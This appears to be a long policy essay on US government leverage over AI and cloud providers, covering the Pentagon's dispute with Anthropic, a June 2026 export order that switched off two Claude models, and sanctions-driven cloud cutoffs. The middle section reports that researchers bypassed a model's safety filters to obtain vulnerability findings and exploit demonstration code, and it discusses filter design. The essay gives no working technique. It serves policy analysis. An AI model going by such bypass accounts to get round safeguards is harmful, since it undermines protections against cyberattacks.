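The Pentagon's simplest way to put pressure on Anthropic was to buy from someone else, and nobody disputed its right to do so. It planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. The $200 million agreement was valuable to Anthropic, but the company could survive without it.

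The rules for contractors threatened far more revenue. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Companies began to pull back before any court had ruled. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for Food and Drug Administration work unrelated to defence. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers were still advising contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

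The public accusations led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Yet Liang notes that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. Some consumers may have admired the refusal, and others may only then have heard of Claude. The government still wanted the technology. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and by April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

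The location of the servers played little part in the dispute. The disputed copies already ran on systems controlled by the Pentagon or its suppliers, so the government had all the control that comes from hosting a model. It still wanted Anthropic's agreement to the terms, because a breach of contract has legal consequences and only Anthropic can supply the next version. The same threats would have worked if Claude had run in Canada, since they concerned who could sell to the US government and its contractors.

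Anthropic's American nationality gave the Pentagon less leverage than it might seem. A large buyer can put the same pressure on a foreign supplier, and the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which depends more on authority over the company, but never invoked it. Being American also helped Anthropic resist, because it could bring First Amendment and due process claims against its own government. Lin observed that the hostile foreign actors Congress had in mind generally lack due process rights. In November, almost nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic was still in court, and the Pentagon had other suppliers but had not obtained the clause it wanted from Anthropic.

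### Rules for every supplier

The federal government had already begun using purchasing rules to influence what models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that should not shape a model's answers. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

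The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance relies mainly on disclosure. Agencies have to ask suppliers for documents such as the usage policy and a description of the model, and to provide a way for users to report biased answers. This is much milder than China's standard, which sets pass rates for political answers before a chatbot reaches the public. But the guidance leaves officials to judge which answers are neutral. People disagree about that, and a company that depends on federal contracts may adjust its model to suit whoever is judging.

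On 5 June 2026, while both of Anthropic's cases were pending, the administration issued a directive on companies that limit government use, extending the issue beyond a single contract. The 2025 order concerns the slant of a model's answers, whereas the demand for lawful uses concerns which tasks a customer may give it.

There is little evidence that either has changed the models sold to the public. The 2025 order applies only to what agencies buy, and says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A developer can satisfy a federal customer with separate standing instructions or a separate model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that the dispute altered the Claude that ordinary customers use. Public models are more likely to change if the cost of keeping two versions leads a company to train one model for everybody,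 but outsiders would struggle to tell such a change from an ordinary update. The export order that shut off two Claude models in the same month as the June directive affected the public much more directly.

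## The June 2026 US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same trained model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with filters that block requests for help with hacking, along with many harmless requests that resemble them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, in which companies and agencies use Anthropic's models to find and fix software weaknesses. The company rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting such weaknesses.

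At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to supply either model to any destination outside the United States or any foreign person inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

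### Two accounts of the flaw

The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and the government heard about it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the weakness made a cyber weapon usable, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might happen within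 weeks.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration code, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the researchers had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which the model's filters block out of caution.

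Anthropic's test shows that what the researchers obtained was not dangerous, but the government was worried about what somebody else might obtain. The model behind Fable 5's filters is the same as Mythos 5, and a person who finds a small gap in the filters may go on to find a larger one. Anthropic replies that expert testers had found no method that unlocks a broad range of harmful behaviour. It also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view fairly, the department's own testers thought well of the filters that the department had judged inadequate.

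Some people suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court over permitted uses of Claude and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. But within two weeks officials were also holding back OpenAI's newest models, which suggests that worry about hacking was at least part of the motive.

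### What the letter relied on

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, an export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, that counts as an export to Brazil.

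BIS normally publishes a rule that lists what needs a licence. It can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular product now needs a licence. The requirement starts at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and had sent some to Nvidia as recently as 2025.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, as codified, allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

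The order covered every foreign person in every country, so a hospital in Oslo needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models had a factual basis, given what they can reportedly do, but it knows of no precedent for applying the provision on military intelligence use so broadly.

It was also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. Three days after the letter, when its legal basis was not yet public, law professor Rozenshtein distinguished three things Commerce might be trying to control.

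| What the control covers | Whom it reaches | How well existing law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign staff, but no ordinary user | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous output, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who receive it | Arguably, because "technology" includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because remote use has not counted as an export |

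The letter took the broadest of these positions. When somebody in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS had concluded that a company does not export ordinary software by letting foreigners use it over the internet from the company's own server, provided they can't download it or receive its code. BIS took the same view of renting out computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

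The government's best answer is that a chatbot, unlike an online spreadsheet, can produce output that is itself controlled technology. If Fable 5 writes a working attack for a foreign user, something that the regulations arguably cover has gone abroad. That supports controlling attack code, but it doesn't obviously support banning a Canadian from asking for help with a contract, unless no filter can reliably separate the two kinds of request. Rozenshtein therefore thought Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution against weak filters, but the two sides disagreed about how strong the filters were.

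Another difficulty, according to Mayer Brown, is that Commerce had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Information counts as technology only if it is necessary for making or using a controlled item, and the letter did not identify one.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already working on a law that would have given the letter a firmer legal basis. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can license and punish, alongside exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country.

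The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. It applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, but wouldn't need their approval.

The bill's supporters were mainly thinking of chips. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, explains that American law stops companies from selling the most advanced chips to China but doesn't clearly stop a Chinese firm from renting them through a cloud service. The Senate's version covers access through cloud infrastructure, which IAPS thinks it defines too narrowly. A finished chatbot might well fall under the House text but not the Senate's.

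Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power in June, which is a fair but not conclusive inference. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt, and *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) says only that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly" address remote access. Courts also give little weight to bills that Congress hasn't enacted. Even the House text would settle only half of the argument over Fable 5, because Commerce would still have to show that a model is an item the Act covers.

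There is no sign that the Senate has voted on either version. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. In late June, Representative Lawler of New York proposed adding the bill's full text to a larger bill, through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, named three chip bills that senators expected to add to the annual defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of them.

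### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not go to court over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to strike down the directive and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion had built its platform with Fable 5 and employs developers who work from Canada.

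Legion LegalTech argues in its complaint that the order goes beyond what the export control statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argues that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion blames only the government and says Anthropic acted under threat of enforcement.

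The 2018 Act largely exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the general statute that people use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore has to show that the department exceeded its powers, which is harder than showing that it acted unreasonably. The advisory opinions and the mismatch between a provision about military intelligence and a worldwide ban offer some support for that argument.

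But the controls ended a week after Legion sued. Courts usually dismiss a case when nothing is left to undo, unless the same party is likely to suffer the same harm again. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have dismissed the case or ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. The government released the version with fewer safeguards first, presumably because it trusted vetted users more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

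Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter. Anthropic had trained the filter, working closely with the government, to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more.

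The extra refusals result from how Anthropic sets its filters. No filter can separate dangerous requests from safe ones perfectly, so Anthropic has its filters also block a band of requests that are probably safe. Someone who gets past a filter then usually reaches only that band and gets nothing harmful. Fable 5 already had a wider band than any earlier Claude model. If Anthropic is right that Amazon's researchers got no further than that band, the new filter mostly blocks work that the company considers safe. The 99 percent figure also applies to only one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

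In his first letter, Lutnick required a licence and did not ask for a filter. The shutdown was how Anthropic complied. The company then built the filter to get the licence requirement removed. What the model would answer therefore changed through the bargaining that followed the order, which had itself determined who could use the model.

The changes concerned help with hacking. Anthropic describes only cybersecurity measures, and there is no evidence that officials asked for different answers on politics. Lutnick wrote on X, more vaguely, that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. An order about political answers would meet a much stronger First Amendment objection than one about attack code, but the engineering would be similar. Anthropic put the new filter in place in under three weeks and mentions no change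 to the model itself.

### Promises to the government

Anthropic also committed to giving officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work with the government's testers on these models. It will quickly tell the government about significant ways to bypass its filters and share the fixes for officials to test. It will also set up joint research teams and provide computing power for government tests.

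Some of the promised work was already under way, since Anthropic had been letting American agencies test models before release for nearly two years, and none of it is legally required. But the company made the promises in the same post that announced the end of the controls, and it had reasons to cooperate. It had just filed to go public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government able to turn off its models at will. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperating may get a company out of such controls sooner than suing. Anthropic's two lawsuits over the Pentagon dispute were months old and far from settled when the controls ended.

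Anthropic is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate the severity of methods that defeat a model's safeguards. The draft considers how much more an attacker can do with a method than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Judging by Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale would make it harder for officials to act on alarm alone, but it would also leave companies with a large part in defining which flaws officials should treat as serious.

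HSF Kramer reports that during the shutdown Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With those records, it could obey a similar order in future by cutting off only foreign nationals. American customers would keep their access, and the government would face fewer complaints at home.

### Whether hosting a copy would have helped

Anthropic sold Fable 5 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run data centres on several continents. In its account of the shutdown, Anthropic names those platforms but does not say where the servers were, so it is unclear whether either model ran outside the United States in June.

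Hosting a copy of the models abroad would not have preserved anyone's access. The licence requirement covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States, so a copy in Frankfurt would have needed a licence to serve Germans. Anthropic also closed the models to every customer, regardless of which data centre handled their requests. Germany could have seized the data centre but, like South Africa in the Nairobi example, would still have depended on foreign staff to run the service.

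American users lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks because the order concerned users' nationality, which nobody could check. Many of these users were in the United States, as were the model's developer and their cloud provider.

Moving Anthropic's servers to another country would have changed little, because the Commerce Department's letter went to an American company about an American product. Location would have mattered more if a Canadian company had developed Fable 5 and served it from Virginia. American export rules cover items on American soil whoever owns them, so the department could have tried sending that company the same letter. The company could then have served its customers from Montreal, as long as it already had a copy of the weights there and enough chips that Washington could not restrict.

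Users were safe from the order if their model didn't depend on Anthropic, or if they held weights that nobody could switch off. The Pentagon was safe because it had copies of Claude Gov on its own systems. Anybody running an open-weight Chinese model on rented machines was also safe, though they got whatever political answers came with the model.

### Allies without Mythos

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations. The EU lost it within days, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House. The shutdown also affected people who defend computer systems in allied countries, and the partial release of 26 June helped only American organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over when its international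 Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 again. Chatham House presumed that the EU would regain access.

The US government therefore still had a say over which allies got Mythos after the licence requirement ended. At the G7, governments tried to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. The scheme would give allies some certainty, but it would also make access something the United States grants to chosen countries. Chatham House expects it to increase fears elsewhere of a cybersecurity gap between countries with and without access.

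Chatham House expects many allies to welcome the end of the controls but objects to the method. Its experts doubt that restrictions can fully stop such capabilities from spreading. Keeping the models from foreign AI safety institutes also leaves fewer people able to study them, and governments would need shared knowledge if an AI-enabled attack set off a financial crisis. The institute expects allies to compete for access while other countries turn to Chinese open models. This is a commentator's forecast, written two days after the controls ended, but the incentive is easy to see in the case of a European agency that spent weeks negotiating for Mythos, had it for a few days at most, and lost it because of a dispute it had no part in.

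Businesses abroad drew a similar lesson. HSF Kramer advised companies to review their contracts and prepare for the sudden loss of any American model they rely on. A multinational's Chicago office might also have a tool that it can't lawfully share with colleagues in Sydney, or with a foreign colleague at the next desk.

### GPT-5.6 and voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, mainly for their ability to help with cyberattacks. It expressly creates no licence or clearance requirement. According to Axios, Sacks secured that limit because he thought licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator. By late June, the government had not published the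 review procedures or the definition of the "covered frontier models" that would qualify.

HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had given officials a preview of the model before release and worked with them to reduce its risks, but the letter still came three days after launch.

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced three new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, but released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked it to limit the release to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) also reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to release the models more widely within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

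No letter or licence requirement forced OpenAI to agree. HSF Kramer doubts that a review is really voluntary when the government can impose export controls on a company days after a launch. The timing supports that view, since OpenAI's main rival had just lost its best product overnight. But neither HSF Kramer nor Chatham House reports an explicit threat, and OpenAI may have had its own worries about misuse of the models.

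An arrangement of this sort is quicker than a law and leaves less of a record. A foreign customer missing from the list has no formal decision to appeal. Days before the June letter, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block dangerous models, after independent assessments and with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Neither company got those protections in June, and Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to write a proper framework if Washington wanted to keep switching models on and off.

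### The November rule on chips

Commerce has not turned the June letter into a general rule about models. The rule that followed, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with remote access to chips. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop customers from evading restrictions on American technology by using data centres in third countries.

The rule regulates the sale of the chips, which avoids the question of whether remote use is an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators'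 measure of chip power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading the chips across several buildings.

Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States.

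As a result, hosting both Amazon and Alibaba looks like a weaker hedge for Malaysia. Amazon can still bring in new chips under the exemption for American companies. Alibaba needs permission from Washington, and may also need it for its existing data centres there if they are large enough. The same applies to a Chinese AI company that rents chips in Malaysia to serve its chatbot abroad. The United States can make the machines that run that chatbot harder to replace, though it has no authority over what the chatbot says.

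The rule also deleted the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The regulations now have no separate listing for AI models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* points out that the rule narrows the department's old position on remote use without fully overturning it. For a foreigner who asks Claude a question, the published guidance is much as it was in 2014. But Commerce has not disowned the opposite view it took in June, and it can send another "is informed" letter the day a company releases a model that worries it.

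## Cloud services cut off under sanctions, and Europe's response

The Commerce Department stopped two AI models with export control law, which covers products. Governments also use sanctions, which bar anyone under their authority from serving listed people or organisations. Sanctions reach everyday cloud services such as email and storage, and the big cloud companies sell AI models through the same accounts and contracts. In 2025, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost Microsoft services because of American sanctions, and an Indian oil refiner lost them because of European sanctions. Microsoft also withdrew services from a unit of the Israeli military that year, under its own terms of service.

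### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and similar offences. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. On 6 February 2025 President Trump responded with an executive order sanctioning the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Americans and American companies may not give a sanctioned person financial, material or technological services. Violators risk up to 20 years in prison and a million-dollar fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the war crimes news site JusticeInfo.

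Court staff told the Associated Press in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, 2025). His bank accounts in Britain had also stopped working.

Microsoft disputes part of this. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that at no point did it "cease or suspend its services to the ICC", and that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". That wording leaves out who disconnected him. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account, and that the company said the decision was made in consultation with the court.

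Microsoft gave a clearer answer in February 2026, when Hugh Milward, a vice-president, told British MPs on the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's access (*UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). When an MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanction and so Khan was cut off, Milward replied, "We did", and added that the court can switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament can.

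The court has declined to comment, so outsiders cannot establish who closed Khan's account. Reports agree that he lost his Microsoft services because of the sanctions, that the rest of the court kept theirs, and that Microsoft and the court discussed it first. Court administrators may well have closed the account after Microsoft explained that it could not go on serving him. If so, the American order still led to the closure, because the court is not American and had no duty to obey the order, but it had a reason to protect its other mailboxes.

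An email from a Microsoft lobbyist to a Dutch senator on 26 May 2025 supports this reading. Microsoft (2025) said that the planned sanctions had once been much broader, that the Dutch government had helped to narrow them, and that Microsoft had held similar talks in Washington. It said it had continued to serve the court because the sanctions were narrowed. The court therefore kept its software because of a choice made in Washington, whatever the terms of its contract.

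Microsoft did not say in its statements where it stored Khan's mailbox, but the order bound it as an American company, so it would have applied anywhere. It is also unclear how quickly Khan lost access, which happened at some point between early February and mid-May. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) dates the lockout to May, probably confusing the event with the news report. It also calls the lockout temporary, but neither Microsoft's statement nor Milward's testimony mentions that Khan got the account back.

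On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court and gave the court and its supporters six months to respond (Anderson, 2026, *US sanctions against the ICC*). Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, had predicted that sanctions on that scale would bring the court to a halt. But on the same day the US Treasury issued a licence, with no end date, that lets American technology companies go on supplying, developing and maintaining the court's business software. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant uncovered the exemption, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄羅斯衛星通訊社, 2026, *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作*). A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions that serve American economic and security interests.

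The licence protects the court from a cutoff for now, but the Treasury can withdraw it. The licence may also leave gaps. A licence for business software clearly covers email, but lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a chatbot that summarises witness statements.

### An Indian refiner on a European list

Nayara Energy runs more than 6,750 petrol stations and a refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. On 18 July 2025 the European Union put Nayara on its Russia sanctions list, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade journal on export controls. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services.

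It is doubtful that European law required Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services. EU sanctions bind people and companies in the Union, companies formed under a member state's law, and other companies for any business they do at least partly in the Union. Nayara's contract was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. The law would have covered that contract if a European subsidiary or data centre helped to provide the service, but reports on the dispute don't name the data centre that held Nayara's data. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

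The exact date of the cut-off is also unclear. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* gives 28 July, but the cut-off probably came earlier, because the Delhi High Court ordered Microsoft to respond to Nayara's petition that day. Either way, Nayara lost its services within ten days of the sanctions.

Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email company, which could provide new mailboxes but could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*. The refinery also had to cut production, but for other reasons. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) cites a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

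Nayara had asked a court for an interim order under India's arbitration law while its contract dispute with Microsoft continued. Microsoft restored the services on Wednesday 30 July, just before the hearing, and said it was talking to the European Union about continuing them. Nayara then withdrew the case. The company announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, but in the order quoted in *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025), the judge wrote only that there was no point in keeping the case open once the services were back. Nayara may return to court if the services are cut off again. *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (Thyagarajan) describes the outcome in the same way. No judge decided whether Microsoft had broken the contract or what the EU rules required.

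Nayara was still on the EU sanctions list when Microsoft restored its email. The law had not changed since the suspension, so Microsoft had either done more than the law required by suspending the services or less than it required by restoring them. The first is much more likely, because Microsoft does so much business in Europe. The Indian court probably sped up the decision to restore them, because it had authority over the subsidiary that signed the contract, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity and Microsoft's talks with Brussels.

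### An Israeli unit and Microsoft's terms of service

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. In a statement first published that May, Microsoft (2025) had said that an internal review and an outside firm found no evidence that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The Guardian's report was more specific, so the company opened a second review.

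On 25 September Microsoft's president told staff that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI services, for one unit of the Israeli defence ministry. According to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), it did so because its standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and its review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story. Because of Microsoft's privacy commitments, the reviewers did not open the customer's files. They worked from the company's own records, such as accounts and internal messages, which included information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

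Smith mentions no order from any government. The pressure came from journalists, staff and the public. Microsoft ended the services 50 days after the Guardian's first article, which gave the customer time to leave. The Guardian identified the customer as Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, and reported that it seems to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud (extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*). Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper. There is no report that Microsoft has restored the services.

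The Netherlands had the strongest territorial claim of any state because the recordings were stored in a Dutch building, but neither Smith nor the Guardian extract mentions any Dutch action. *Complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* (O'Carroll, 2025) reports that in December 2025 campaigners filed a data protection complaint in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters, accusing the company of facilitating war crimes and obscuring evidence of illegal data processing. EU data law normally puts the regulator of a company's main European base in charge. The company's location therefore tends to determine who enforces the law, even when the law applies because the data is processed in Europe.

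### Why companies cut off more than the law requires

Lawyers call it overcompliance when a company stops more business than sanctions forbid. Nayara's case is probably an example, and the court in The Hague has faced many others. Some non-governmental organisations stopped working with the court after the February 2025 order, and the leaders of one would not reply to its officials' emails, according to the Altoona Mirror's *US sanctions interfere with war crimes investigations* (2025).

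Providers have reason to drop customers even when a sanctions penalty is unlikely, mainly because serving a customer illegally can cost them far more than dropping one wrongly. Suppose a provider earns $20,000 a year from a customer and could be fined $1 million for serving it illegally. Considering money alone, it should drop the customer once it thinks the chance of a penalty exceeds 2 percent. The risk of prison for its managers would lower that threshold. A customer wrongly cut off can usually claim only what its contract allows, and many contracts cap that amount.

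Vague rules make working with the court seem riskier to suppliers. Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition of groups that support the court, told JusticeInfo that her colleagues ask every day what "material support" and "providing services" mean. Each new name on the sanctions list makes that harder to answer. By early 2026 the United States had sanctioned eleven people at the court, including judges and deputy prosecutors. Thorne described a growing "web" in which staff and suppliers can't tell which activities might involve a sanctioned person. Even a shared document folder could involve one. Quiet exemptions help less than public ones, because a small supplier that never hears of the Treasury licence will act as if there were none.

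The executive order also creates risks for companies outside the United States, according to Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025), a commentary on an international law blog. Washington can sanction a foreign company that helps a sanctioned person, and the company may then lose its American bank, its suppliers and its software. This risk may explain why the Dutch company ProcoliX, which had provided the court with cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts in September 2026. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press, says the company feared American sanctions. The United States had not yet sanctioned the court as an institution, and Microsoft was still serving it when ProcoliX, a European company with European servers, withdrew.

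Other pressures discourage companies from cutting off customers. Milward told MPs that a company that willingly did so would not stay in business for long. The Dutch government talks to the International Criminal Court's suppliers to discourage overcompliance, and states that negotiate with Washington point out that sanctions on the court also hurt American companies. Microsoft's lawyers have looked for a way to comply without closing accounts. They now argue that the company only provides a platform and that customers decide which of their employees may use it, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. No court has tested this argument. If it holds, it would keep Microsoft out of the next such dispute, but the customer would have to choose between its sanctioned employee and its software.

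### Promises from American providers

Large American companies control about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market, so European governments pressed them for guarantees. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Microsoft about access to data under the CLOUD Act, and the company could not give a guarantee. Its answer would have been the same if Khan had never lost his email, since orders to hand over records and orders to stop serving someone rest on different laws. Encrypting files gives a customer some protection against an order to hand over records, but none against an order to cut off service.

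In London, MPs asked about the second kind of order, and what would happen if the White House used cloud services as it had used tariffs. Milward offered contracts in which Microsoft promises to defend its government customers in American courts, and a version of its cloud, Azure Local, that can run some kinds of work for a time without a connection to Microsoft. The company has also created a new EU governance structure that Britain could join. Milward also argued that the United States has little interest in cutting off an ally that buys one of its main exports. The committee's chair answered that Washington had just been threatening to invade Greenland.

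Going to court takes months, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, and a company normally has to comply in the meantime. The offline version is more useful because it keeps working during the case, but it would gradually become outdated once Microsoft's updates stopped.

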